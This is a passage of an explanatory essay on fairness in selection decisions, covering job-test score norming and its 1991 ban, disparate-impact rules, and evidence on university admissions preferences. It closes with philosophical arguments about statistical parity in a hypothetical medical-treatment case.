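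The committee's argument still depends partly on discrimination. Test error determines the size of the adjustment, but the committee itself stressed that low scorers of every race face the same risk of wrongful rejection. A white applicant with a low score who would make a good carpenter gets nothing from the adjustment, which is one of Gottfredson's main objections. To explain why the service should adjust the scores of racial groups rather than those of all low scorers, the committee needs its remark about burdens, which appeals to discrimination.

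Gottfredson also objects that the committee counted one kind of mistake and neglected the other. She simulated an adjustment for the carpenters that would equalise the rejection of good workers. The number of good Black carpenters who failed would drop from 8 to 2, but the number of poor ones who passed would rise from 5 to 17, or 55% of the Black carpenters who passed. She concludes that the committee had presented a value judgement as a scientific finding. She is right that no statistic can show which error matters more, but her example is harsher than the typical case because the carpenters' scores differed by about 1.25 standard deviations. She also argues that the committee underestimated the test's validity, which would make its adjustments too large. But even at a validity of 0.5, the committee's formula would close three quarters of the gap.

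The committee looked for a way to avoid taking referrals away from white applicants. Under its Combined Rules plan, an office would refer everyone who qualified on either ranking. In the committee's example, an employer with two vacancies asks to see four people. Ranking by raw score yields three white applicants and one Black applicant, ranking within groups yields one white and three Black, and the combined plan yields three of each. Nobody loses a referral, but six people compete for the two jobs instead of four. The committee conceded that white applicants could also complain about the added competition.

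### The legal objection and the 1991 ban

In November 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, the Justice Department's head of civil rights, objected in writing to the Employment Service that the law allowed racial preferences only as a last resort against "persistent and egregious discrimination by the specific employer". The service applied its tables for every employer, including those that had never discriminated. Reynolds also cited Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, which states that it doesn't require preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance.

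Earlier that year, in *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education*, the Supreme Court had ruled that "societal discrimination" was not enough to justify preferences that burden other people. This comes close to rejecting the injustice rule, at least for public bodies. The sales firm's applicants from group b were poor because of what society had done to them, and the firm itself may have done nothing wrong.

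Courts were more willing to accept other reasons. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* describes a case in which an appeals court approved adding 250 points to each minority candidate's score on a promotion exam to correct a measurement bias, because there was evidence that the written part underpredicted their performance. The Supreme Court also let employers adopt voluntary plans to open up traditionally segregated job categories. The Employment Service could not easily rely on those rulings because it was not the employer.

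The programme ended before a court had ruled on it. In the summer of 1990 a whistle-blower gave the conversion tables to a newspaper in Richmond, Virginia. On July 10 the Labor Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, suspended use of the test for a two-year study. According to Gottfredson, the committee's definition of fairness had meanwhile entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When this became known, the sponsors of the next bill, who were already denying that it would impose quotas, agreed to a ban on ranking scores within racial groups.

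Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It has no exception for adjustments that correct test error, so it forbids both the committee's remedy and the stronger one that the injustice rule would require. An American sales firm could not lawfully hire 30 people from each racial group by setting a lower pass mark on a sales test for one group.

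Some employers tried grouping scores into bands instead. Applicants whose scores differed by less than the test's margin of error counted as tied, and the employer could then choose a minority applicant among them. Gottfredson points out that on one common test, the band could be almost as wide as the average gap between Black and white applicants. She considers the method another pretext for equalizing hiring rates.

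### The four-fifths rule

Although the 1991 Act banned the most direct way to equalise results, employers still had a reason to want equal results. In 1978 four federal agencies had adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the four-fifths rule of thumb. If a is the group with the highest acceptance rate, the rule can be written as

P(D = 1 | A = b) / P(D = 1 | A = a) ≥ 0.8

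Statistical parity would require equal referral rates, a ratio of 1, while the four-fifths rule requires a ratio of only 0.8. In the committee's example, referral by raw score selects 4% of minority applicants and 20% of majority applicants, a ratio of 0.2. The office would have had to refer 16% of minority applicants to meet the rule. Even then, a ratio below 0.8 is only evidence of disparate impact, which the employer can answer by showing that the test is related to the job.

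A Justice Department representative told the committee that validating a test could cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars. Under the guidelines, an employer could avoid a validation study by switching to a procedure with no disparate impact. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor acknowledged in a 1988 Supreme Court opinion that the focus on statistics could put "undue pressure" on employers. An employer could be sued by minority applicants over a gap in its results, or by white applicants if it used race to remove the gap.

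The rule doesn't require anyone to show that injustice caused the gap. The committee found that federal policy rested on a usually unspoken assumption that ability and preparation are distributed much alike across groups, so an imbalance points to discrimination unless the employer can explain it. This resembles the "We're All Equal" worldview. But the committee thought the evidence showed real differences in job-related skills, which it considered an unsurprising result of extreme disadvantage.

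### The rules in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the doctrine of disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to abandon it as far as the law allows. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices, did so in August 2026. The commission argued that the doctrine effectively requires companies to make decisions based on race, Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported. This is a stronger version of O'Connor's worry.

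In June 2026, three years after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew decades-old documents on voluntary affirmative action, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

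The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a description that fits the 1978 guidelines. If the EEOC withdraws them, the four-fifths rule will lose its main official backing, though courts and employers could still use it as a benchmark.

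On December 8, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The reports covered employees rather than applicants, so they never showed acceptance rates directly, but investigators could use them to decide where to look. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, had urged readers to oppose the change before the public comment period closed in August.

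Title VII remains in force despite these steps, including its ban on adjusting test scores by race. The 1991 Act that added the ban also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and an executive order cannot remove that provision. Rejected applicants can still sue over a test that screens out their group without good reason, but they can expect little help from the federal government.

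## University admissions: does preferential selection help those it selects?

High school grades and test scores predict how well students will do at university, but they also reflect the schools students attended. Hertweck and colleagues list differences in school quality among the circumstances that turn equal potential into unequal abilities. Under the injustice rule, if past segregation left children in one group with worse schools, universities should accept both groups at the same rate. Admissions may seem like the best case for the rule, since children don't choose their schools and universities exist to teach people what they don't yet know.

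The rule rests on the assumption that a place benefits whoever receives it. That is usually true of a sales job, because the alternative may be no job at all. But applicants rejected by one university often go to another, so the benefit of a place is only the difference between the two. A student who would have done better at the other university is worse off for being admitted.

American universities used preferential selection on a large scale. *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) describes the rules in the 1990s at Berkeley, the most selective campus of the University of California. Berkeley combined school grades and test scores into an index with a maximum of 8,000. Under one version of its rules, it guaranteed a place to anyone above 7,150, or above 6,500 for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants, whom researchers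 call underrepresented minorities. An applicant with a grade average of 3.6 out of 4 and 600 out of 800 on each of five tests would have an index of 6,600, which guaranteed a place to an underrepresented minority applicant. Berkeley rejected most white and Asian applicants below 7,000.

A university that wanted to equalise acceptance rates exactly would have to set a lower bar for one group, as Berkeley did. How Berkeley's students fared is therefore relevant to the injustice rule, even though Berkeley was not aiming for exactly equal rates.

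### The mismatch hypothesis

According to the mismatch hypothesis, which Bleemer traces to the economist Thomas Sowell in 1972, students admitted through preferential selection would do better at a less selective university, where their classmates are about as well prepared as they are. If so, the harm should be greatest in science, where each course builds on the last and a student who falls behind early may never catch up.

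*University Differences in the Graduation of Minorities in STEM Fields* (Arcidiacono, Aucejo and Hotz, 2016) provides some of the main evidence for the hypothesis. It covers nearly 69,000 students who entered the University of California between 1995 and 1997. The median minority student Berkeley admitted had weaker grades and test scores than the median white or Asian applicant it rejected. At Berkeley, 68% of minority students graduated within five years, compared with 86% of other students. At Riverside, the least selective campus, the figures were 59% and 63%.

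Testing for mismatch requires estimating how the same students would have done on another campus, which these rates can't show. The gap between the groups was much wider at Berkeley than at Riverside, but minority students still graduated more often at Berkeley. Their higher graduation rate doesn't show that Berkeley helped them, because they arrived better prepared than minority students at Riverside.

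Arcidiacono and colleagues did this with a statistical model in which a student's chance of finishing a degree depends on preparation, campus and subject. Students with similar grades may differ in ways their records don't show, such as ambition, so the model also includes which campuses each student applied to and which made an offer. The table gives the model's predictions of how minority students who started in science at Berkeley would have done at Riverside.

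| Preparation | Science degree, Berkeley | Science degree, Riverside | Any degree, Berkeley | Any degree, Riverside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8.0% | 17.8% | 47.4% | 50.2% |
| Second quarter | 18.1% | 28.1% | 59.9% | 59.3% |
| Third quarter | 30.0% | 37.4% | 67.4% | 64.9% |
| Top quarter | 43.8% | 46.8% | 74.9% | 70.5% |
| All | 27.5% | 34.7% | 64.6% | 62.8% |

The least prepared students would have been more than twice as likely to earn a science degree at Riverside. Their chance of earning any degree would have been about the same, and the best prepared students would have been less likely to graduate there. So the model mostly shows students switching from science to another subject. The least prepared science students at UCLA are an exception, since their overall graduation rate would have been about 8 percentage points higher at Santa Cruz, another less selective campus.

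Giving up science may still be a loss. Using separate survey data, Arcidiacono and colleagues found that science graduates of less selective universities earned more than graduates in other subjects from more selective ones. They consider two explanations for why students went to Berkeley anyway. If students knew the odds and wanted the more prestigious degree, the admissions preferences made them better off. If they didn't know how demanding science courses would be, the preferences may have harmed them. In that case, the university could tell applicants how students like them have fared in each subject and let them decide whether to accept an offer.

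The effect did not depend on race. The model predicts nearly the same gain for poorly prepared white and Asian students who started in science at Berkeley, but there were very few of them.

### What happened when California banned preferences

In November 1996, California's voters approved Proposition 209, which banned racial preferences at the state's public universities, beginning with the students who entered in 1998. If the mismatch hypothesis were right, minority students should have done better afterwards.

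*Affirmative action and university fit* (Arcidiacono, Aucejo and colleagues, 2014) found that minority students' graduation rate within the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after the state banned racial preferences in public university admissions. It attributed only 18% of that rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. But the ban also changed who was at the university, and Bleemer argues that the increase reflects unmeasured differences between the students before and after. The 2014 data recorded grades and test scores only in broad categories, and when he replaced these with exact figures, the effect disappeared.

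Bleemer avoided part of the problem by studying everyone who applied to the university as a freshman from within California between 1994 and 2002, wherever they ended up. He linked their applications to national records of college degrees and to California wage records up to 2017. He then compared the change in minority applicants' results with the change among white and Asian applicants from the same high schools with similar grades and scores:

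effect of the ban = (minority result after − before) − (white and Asian result after − before)

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected everyone, such as growing competition for places.

| Result for minority applicants | Change after the ban |
|---|---|
| Enrolled at Berkeley, UCLA or San Diego | −7.6 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | About −0.7 points, not clearly different from zero |
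| Earned a bachelor's degree, lowest-scoring quarter | −4.3 points |
| Earned a science degree | −1.0 point |
| Earned a graduate degree | −1.3 points |
| Average yearly wages, ages 24 to 34 | −5% |

These are averages over all minority applicants. Many of them would have gone to the same university with or without the ban, so the effect on those whose university changed was probably much larger.

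Bleemer also tested the explanation behind the mismatch hypothesis. After the ban, minority students in introductory science courses were better matched to their classmates, ranking about 4 percentiles higher among them on the SAT, but their grades and their likelihood of continuing to the next course did not change noticeably. Before the ban, they had been 11 percentage points less likely to continue than other students, a gap that their earlier schooling and preparation fully explain.

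Hispanic applicants' wages fell after the ban, but Bleemer found no evidence of a fall for Black applicants, even though the quality of their universities and their degree results worsened at least as much. There were fewer Black applicants, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The wage data cover only people working in California, and minority applicants' relative wages were already falling before 1998. When Bleemer corrected for that trend by ranking each person's wages among those of slightly older graduates of the same ethnicity, he still found a drop of about one percentile, or roughly $1,900 a year.

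The two research teams may disagree partly because they considered different moves. Arcidiacono and colleagues imagined moving a student from Berkeley to Riverside. Under the real ban, students who lost a place at Berkeley took places at less selective campuses, displacing others, and those with the lowest scores mostly went to less selective public colleges, often outside the University of California. A student can be better off at Riverside than at Berkeley and still be worse off after a ban that leaves her at neither. Bleemer's results are the better guide to what a ban does because he observed one, while Arcidiacono and colleagues made predictions about a move that few students made.

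Bleemer estimates that the ban also discouraged about 1,200 Black and Hispanic students a year from applying, and that the university would have accepted most of them. His main results exclude these students.

### The students who lost places

An applicant displaced by a preference has the opposite complaint, that someone else took a place she would have used well. Bleemer estimated this loss using a cutoff in Berkeley's admissions rules. In 1996 and 1997, Berkeley admitted nearly all white and Asian applicants above a certain index score but only about half of those just below it. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff were almost identical, so any later difference between them should come from Berkeley's offer.

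He found no measurable difference in wages or graduate school enrolment. Only about a third of the additional applicants whom Berkeley admitted above the cutoff for guaranteed admission enrolled, and most of those who did would otherwise have gone to UCLA, San Diego or an out-of-state university of similar quality. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit from going to Berkeley. They also concern applicants near the cutoff, who may have differed from those who gained places after the ban.

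Displacement also affects the California comparison. White and Asian applicants took many of the places that minority students lost, so their gains could account for some of the gap that Bleemer measured. They outnumbered minority applicants by about four to one, so any gains were spread over a larger group, and Bleemer estimates that these gains could explain no more than a fifth of the gap.

Texas provides clearer evidence on both sides. After a court struck down the state's affirmative action programme, Texas guaranteed a place at any of its public universities, including the flagship in Austin, to everyone in the top 10% of their high school class. The rule compares students only with others at their own school, much as the job-test tables ranked people only within their own racial group.

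*Winners and Losers?* (Black, Denning and Rothstein, 2023) compares students before and after Texas's top 10% rule took effect in 1998. Those who gained access were top students at schools that had sent few people to Austin. Those who lost it ranked just below the top 10% at schools that had sent many. The state hadn't systematically recorded class rank before the rule, so the researchers trained a program on later students to predict which earlier students would have been in the top 10%. They measured how each group fared relative to students the rule was unlikely to affect.

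| | Gained access | Lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the Austin campus | +5.3 points | −3.7 points |
| Graduated from a four-year college in Texas | +3.7 points | No significant change |
| Earnings about a decade after high school | Higher | No significant change |

These figures come from the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2020 summary, *Results of Texas's Experiment in Increasing College Diversity*. According to Black and colleagues' 2019 draft, about two thirds of the displaced students went to less selective four-year public universities and the rest to community colleges. The newcomers at Austin graduated at about the same rate as the average student there.

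Black and colleagues say they can't fully explain why a place at the university mattered to one group of students but not the other. They suspect that displaced students had families who could support them through any college, while students from poorer schools depended more on what the university provided. If so, moving a place from an advantaged student to a disadvantaged one can do more good than harm, whether or not an injustice caused the difference between them.

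The Texas results are weaker evidence about lower admission bars. The students who gained access had higher test scores than those who lost it, so the mismatch hypothesis does not concern them. The rule also drew some of them into Texas's public universities from outside the system, and the researchers couldn't separate the benefit of going to college at all from that of going to a more selective one. Like Arcidiacono and colleagues, they found a harm in science, as the students who gained access became less likely to earn a science degree.

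The evidence supports a narrow version of the mismatch hypothesis, in which some weakly prepared students would be more likely to finish a science degree at a less demanding university. The claim that preferences leave their recipients worse off overall has much less support. Bleemer also cites two studies of caste-based university preferences in India, one of which found that they improved grades and the other that they improved wages.

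Bleemer's findings support preferences, but they don't support the injustice rule as it stands. The rule depends only on whether groups have equal potential and whether injustice made them unequal. If Bleemer had found that preferences lowered graduation rates and wages, the schools would have been just as unequal and the rule would still have required equal acceptance rates. Anyone who would have changed their mind because of such a finding already thinks the effects on students matter too.

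### The 2023 Supreme Court ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions of the kind that Harvard and the University of North Carolina practised. The vote was 6–3 in the North Carolina case and 6–2 in the Harvard case, in which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson did not take part. The Court held that both universities had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It found that their goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure, and that their programs used race as a negative against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no clear end point.

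Neither Harvard nor the University of North Carolina relied on past injustice to justify its admissions policy, because that argument had failed decades earlier. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a medical school defended reserving places for minority students partly as a way to counter the effects of discrimination in society. Justice Lewis Powell rejected that justification and accepted only the educational benefits of a diverse student body. In 2023 the majority again found societal discrimination insufficient, though it still allowed race-based measures to remedy specific, identified violations of the law. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution's guarantee of equality permits race-conscious measures in a society that has never been colourblind.

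The injustice rule's aim conflicts with the ruling, as does its justification. The universities had suggested that they could stop preferential selection once minority students were adequately represented. The Court replied that comparing a class's racial makeup with a benchmark such as the population amounts to racial balancing, which it called "patently unconstitutional". A university that aimed for equal acceptance rates between racial groups would face the same objection.

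The Court also reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants comes at the expense of others. The number of places is limited, but the studies from California and Texas suggest that the benefits students get from those places are not zero-sum. The Court's objection doesn't depend on the size of the loss, however, since an applicant can object to being turned away because of her race even if she does equally well elsewhere.

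Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected her life, if they tie it to her character or to an ability she would bring. An admissions officer can therefore give weight to an injustice the applicant herself overcame, but not to one her group suffered.

The first results varied between universities. By the universities' own figures, Black students made up 5% of the class that entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024, down from an average of 13% in previous years, while their share at Yale stayed at 14%. Most students who entered four-year courses that year will not graduate before 2028, so it is too soon to measure the ruling's effect on degrees or earnings.

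### Selecting by region instead of race

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that fairness research concentrates too much on traits such as race and sex. They want auditors to measure social determinants, the features of places, institutions or policies that can hold people back, such as school funding per pupil. People of the same race and sex can live under very different conditions. In California, the median income of Black women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived.

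Tang and colleagues use a model of college admissions with a rich region and a poor one. Minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region, where applicants are less well prepared. Within each region, race makes no difference to preparation. Suppose a college has 200 places for 1,000 applicants, and that, wherever it sets the bar, applicants from the rich region are twice as likely to clear it. The college could set one bar for everyone, equalise acceptance rates between racial groups or equalise them between regions:

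| Applicants | One bar | Equal rates by race | Equal rates by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minority, poor region | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 100 minority, rich region | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| 200 others, poor region | 25 | 23 | 40 |
| 500 others, rich region | 125 | 117 | 100 |

If the college holds all applicants to the same bar, it accepts about 17% of minority applicants and 21% of the others. Equalising acceptance rates by race brings both to 20%. But minority applicants from the rich region then benefit proportionally as much as those from the poor region, and non-minority applicants from the poor region lose places although their schools were just as bad. If the college equalises rates by region instead, it also accepts 20% of each racial group, and everyone from the poor region benefits.

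Tang and colleagues prove that a quota reserving places by race can make the college harder to enter for a non-minority applicant from the poor region than for a minority applicant from the rich one. In their model, this harm is more likely when the quota is larger or the regions are more alike. A quota that does little harm while regional inequality is severe may therefore become unfair as that inequality falls, which is a reason to reduce it over time.

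Equal rates by region produce equal rates by race only because the model assumes that race has no effect within a region. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out discrimination inside a school. If teachers in the poor region expect less of minority pupils, those pupils will be less well prepared than their neighbours, and a gap between racial groups will remain. The results in Texas were similar. The students who gained access to Austin were more racially diverse than the student body there, but less diverse than the state's school population.

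Choosing by region doesn't avoid the question of mismatch either. In the example, the college accepts the top 20% of the poor region instead of the top 12.5%, so the additional students are less well prepared than any it would have accepted from there under a single admission standard. The model doesn't cover what happens after admission, so it can't show whether those students would benefit. Tang and colleagues prefer to target the underlying conditions. If a government raised school funding in the poor region, more pupils there would meet the same standard as everyone else, though this would help only those still in school.

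## Treating a disease that injustice has made more common in one group

A sales job or a university place usually benefits the person who gets it, but most medical treatments have side effects and help only people who have the disease. Hertweck and colleagues use this difference to construct a case in which the injustice rule requires equal acceptance rates even though they would only hurt people.

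### A disorder that pollution makes more common

They imagine a severe congenital disorder that causes great pain and drastically shortens life. A child either has it or doesn't. All children would face the same risk in the same circumstances, but the risk rises if the mother breathes in certain pollutants during pregnancy. Mothers in group b are more likely to live near the factories that emit them. Employers discriminate against these women, so many are poor and can't afford to move. As a result, the disorder is more common among children in group b.

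An expensive therapy cures the disorder but causes a migraine about once a month. It works only on a developing fetus, so doctors have to give it to the mother before the illness has fully appeared. For a child who would otherwise have the disorder, the cure is well worth the migraines. For any other child, the therapy only causes migraines. A program predicts without error, from a non-invasive examination, which children will have the disorder, and the clinic treats only those children's mothers.

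Both conditions of the injustice rule hold. The groups have equal potential, since their children would be equally healthy if their mothers breathed the same air. Injustice has made them unequal, and Hertweck and colleagues point out that this view doesn't depend on luck egalitarianism, because more moderate theories also condemn discrimination that keeps people in polluted neighbourhoods. The clinic's records are accurate, so there is no measurement bias. Under the rule, the clinic should therefore treat the same share of each group, but if it followed the perfect predictor, it would treat more of group b.

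In the hiring case, injustice lowered group b's acceptance rate, and parity would have raised it. Here injustice raises the rate at which group b is accepted for treatment, because the people it harmed need treatment more often.

### Why nobody can object to the unequal rates

Hertweck and colleagues argue that the perfect predictor is perfectly fair because nobody has a moral claim against it. A person has such a claim only if they have some reason to prefer a different way of distributing the therapy. Under the perfect predictor, every child who would have the disorder gets the cure, which is the best result available to that child despite the migraines, and every other child avoids the migraines. This is true in both groups, so no child would be better off under any other rule.

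This conclusion is unusually strong because nobody in the clinic has a claim that other people's claims must outweigh. In most disputes about fairness somebody does, as the applicants from group a who lost sales jobs under parity did.

Equal rates, however, would give someone a claim even if reaching them took only one wrong decision. Either a child with the disorder would go without the cure, or a healthy child would get migraines for no reason. That child would have a claim against parity, and nobody would have a claim in its favor. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that enforcing parity here would be morally wrong, with no need to ask whose claim is stronger.

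A mother in group b might reply that she does have a complaint, since her child would probably have been healthy if employers had treated her fairly. Her complaint is serious, but it is against the employers and the polluters. Cleaner air or the money to move would help remedy it, but equalizing treatment rates between the groups would not.

The argument also assumes that the child has the migraines. If the mother had them, she might have a reason to refuse a therapy that benefits only her child. The clinic couldn't settle that conflict within the family by matching the two groups' rates.

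### How this differs from a utilitarian argument

Utilitarians would also reject parity here, because it lowers total well-being. But adding up well-being can justify sacrificing one person for others. A utilitarian would have to approve of a different rule that left one child with the disorder untreated if it spared enough healthy children their migraines. Rawls objected that this kind of reasoning ignores the separateness of persons, because the untreated child gets nothing from the other children's relief.

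Under the argument from claims, we consider the decision from each person's point of view in turn and never add up gains and losses. The argument would not support sacrificing the child, who clearly has a claim against that rule. Hertweck and colleagues call their argument contractualist. Contractualists ask whether a rule can be justified to each person it affects. Contractualism and utilitarianism agree in the pollution case, so the verdict is more secure than if it depended on either theory alone.

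### Ten thousand pregnancies in each group

Suppose each group has 10,000 pregnancies, and 200 children in group b and 100 in group a would have the disorder. With the perfect predictor, the clinic treats 2% of group b and 1% of group a. The table compares this with three ways of reaching parity.

| Treatment rate | Children in group b left with the disorder | Healthy children in group a given migraines | Children worse off than under the predictor |
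|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in group b, 1% in group a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% in both | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.5% in both | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 2% in both | 0 | 100 | 100 |

As with the lender who could foresee every repayment, any common rate between the two base rates produces the same number of errors, but the errors are not equally bad. At 1%, a hundred children in the group that injustice has already harmed live short and painful lives, while at 2%, a hundred children in the other group get monthly migraines. Both results satisfy parity, as would treating nobody, which would leave all 300 children with the disorder.

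One argument for the 2% rate is that it would make the groups equally healthy, with 200 children in each who have migraines and none who have the disorder. Under the perfect predictor, group b has twice as many children with migraines as group a because of injustice. But the 2% rate closes that gap by levelling down. It harms a hundred healthy children and helps nobody in group b. The clinic would also have to pay for a hundred extra courses of an expensive therapy.

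### Objections to the example

One objection is that the example is unfair to the injustice rule, because the therapy would harm most of the people who might receive it, and the rule may have been meant only for things that everyone wants. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many decisions in debates about fair algorithms are like the therapy, in that a favorable outcome can harm the person who receives it. A university may be too demanding for a student's present skills, and a prisoner released on parole may reoffend and return to prison with a worse record.

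The university example is weak because evidence from California indicates that preferential selection mostly helped the people it was meant to help. Loans are a better example, since a default can hurt the borrower. The reply therefore succeeds for some decisions. Someone could limit the injustice rule to decisions that benefit whoever receives them, but they would then be conceding that a decision's effects matter too.

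Another way to save the rule would be to apply it only when injustice has lowered a group's acceptance rate, but whether this excludes the clinic depends on how its positive decision is described. If the positive decision is to give a mother the therapy, injustice has raised group b's rate, and the amended rule does not apply. If it is to spare her the therapy, the perfect predictor accepts 98% of group b and 99% of group a, so injustice has lowered group b's rate and the amended rule requires parity. Choosing between the descriptions requires knowing which decision is good for whom.

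Another objection is that the example has little to do with fairness, because a clinic that cared only about efficiency would also use the perfect predictor. Hertweck and colleagues answer that if the efficient solution is sometimes clearly the fair one, a theory of fairness should explain why. They suggest judging fairness standards by how decisions distribute utility and by what caused the differences between groups.

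The answer is good, but the example offers little guidance on what that theory should be. Under the perfect predictor, every child gets the best result available, which is acceptable under almost any theory that takes people's interests into account. Such theories lead to different conclusions only when one person's gain is another's loss.

### Adding utility to the stages of a decision

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, take up the suggestion. They add a fifth stage, the decision's utility for the person it affects, to the four that run from potential to decision. Its purpose is to show what ought to be equal between groups, and they stress that they don't want to maximise the sum of utilities.

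How much the added stage matters depends on the decision. Weerts and colleagues compare three examples:

- An employer screens CVs to choose whom to interview. By assumption, every candidate is qualified enough to benefit from an interview, so a gap in interview rates is also a gap in benefits.
- A bank decides on loans. A loan helps a borrower who can repay it and harms one who can't.
- A clinic predicts who will get a deadly disease and gives those people a preventive treatment with severe side effects. The treatment helps only if the prediction is right.

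In the last two examples, utility depends on the person's real situation as well as on the decision. Two groups may therefore benefit equally despite different acceptance rates, or unequally despite equal ones.

Weerts and colleagues describe a clinic much like the one in the pollution case, but with a more ordinary cause of disease. Everyone has the same innate potential to develop the disease, but one group has a higher risk because it has less access to good nutrition. Past injustice has left its members poorer, so more of them live in areas where few shops sell affordable, nutritious food, and they can't afford to move. Weerts and colleagues argue that enforcing parity would mean diagnosing fewer people in this group and so denying some of them preventive treatment. Ignoring the group's higher risk would add to the damage that injustice has already done to its members' health.

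Doctors could also reach parity by treating more people in the other group. This can make the two groups equally healthy, as the 2% row in the table shows, so it would satisfy a standard that required only equal utility between groups. We can reject it only if we also consider the claims of the healthy people who would suffer the side effects.

Weerts and colleagues conclude that parity can be justified as a remedy for unjust life's bias if the groups have equal potential and the decision benefits everyone who receives it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that using parity implicitly assumes that everyone wants the positive decision. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) adds that a person's claim to utility may depend on other facts, such as their effort.

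The same decision can also affect one group more than another. An interview usually means more to someone who is unemployed, and an unnecessary treatment does more damage to someone in poor health. If injustice has made a group's unemployment higher or its health worse, equal treatment and even equal accuracy could still leave it worse off. Weerts and colleagues think the right standard then depends on how one values each outcome, and that neither parity nor equal error rates will be right in general.

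### When the predictor makes mistakes

No clinic has a perfect predictor. Hertweck and colleagues defend assuming one on the grounds that a single case, even a hypothetical one, is enough to refute a general rule. They add that some clinical predictions are already highly accurate, and that people often act on them as if they were certain. This leaves open how much of the argument holds for a fallible test.

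Suppose the test detects 90% of the children who will have the disorder and wrongly flags 1% of the others, in both groups.

| | Group b | Group a |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the disorder whom the test detects | 180 | 90 |
| Children with the disorder whom it misses | 20 | 10 |
| Healthy children it wrongly flags | 98 | 99 |
| Treatment rate | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Risk after a positive result | 65% | 48% |
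| Risk after a negative result | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The parents no longer know whether their child will have the disorder, but they know the risk. Since the disorder is so much worse than a monthly migraine, a family with a 48% or 65% risk has good reason to want the therapy, and a family with a risk of one or two in a thousand probably has good reason to refuse it. To equalize the two groups' treatment rates, the clinic would have to either turn away 89 families in group b with a positive result or treat 89 families in group a with a negative result, nearly all of whose children would be healthy. So if each family judges by its test result, nobody has a reason to prefer parity.

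The argument is weaker after the children are born. The 30 children whom the test missed would have been better off with the therapy, and the 197 it wrongly flagged would have been better off without it, so both have grounds for complaint. Making the test more sensitive would help the missed children but would usually flag more healthy ones. The clinic now has to weigh the children's claims against each other, and utilitarians and contractualists may disagree about how to do it. Parity would not make this easier, because withdrawing the therapy from families with a positive result would add to the missed cases in group b.

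The mistakes may also fall unevenly on the groups. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) argue that a theory of justice describes how benefits should ideally be distributed between individuals. Real systems always fall short of this ideal, and they argue that the proper role of fairness criteria is to check whether this happens more often for one group. In one of their examples, each patient needs a whole pill to recover and half a pill does nothing, so a fairness criterion should compare the share of each group that stays sick.

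The clinic leaves 20 children in group b and 10 in group a with the disorder. The test works equally well for both groups, but pollution has made the disorder more common in group b, so the test misses more cases there. Weerts and colleagues think that members of a group that has already suffered from injustice could have reason to reject a predictor that reproduces it. If so, the history of the disorder matters to how the clinic should act, but it is a reason to move further from parity. To miss only 10 children in group b, the clinic would have to detect 190 of the 200, which would raise the group's already higher treatment rate. It could do this without treating low-risk families by more carefully examining mothers who live near the factories.

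A test may also work less well for one group. Weerts and colleagues describe a disease that affects two groups equally but more often has no symptoms in one of them, so doctors underestimate how common it is there. Parity is best suited to cases where both groups are equally affected, but even here, equal treatment rates would require doctors to treat more people in the group with more symptomless cases without any evidence about which of them are ill.

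Making the error rates equal can also make decisions worse for some patients. The method Hardt and colleagues proposed sometimes equalises the rates by making random decisions in the group for which the predictions are better. In hiring, wrongly rejecting someone from that group at least frees a job for somebody else, but Weerts and colleagues point out that giving one patient a worse diagnosis does not help another.

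### A care programme that chose patients by predicted cost

The argument from claims holds only if treating one patient takes nothing from another. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, similarly distinguish two kinds of medical prediction. They call a prediction non-polar if the doctor and patient both simply want it to be accurate, as when they weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms. They call it polar if patients have an interest in a particular result, as when a hospital uses risk scores to ration places in a programme. They think concerns about fairness apply only to polar predictions, although biased data can harm patients either way.

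When treatment is scarce, patients have competing claims to it, but scarcity does not make parity any better for the disadvantaged group. If the clinic could afford only 200 courses of the therapy, parity would allot 100 to each group, enough for every child with the disorder in group a but only half of those in group b.

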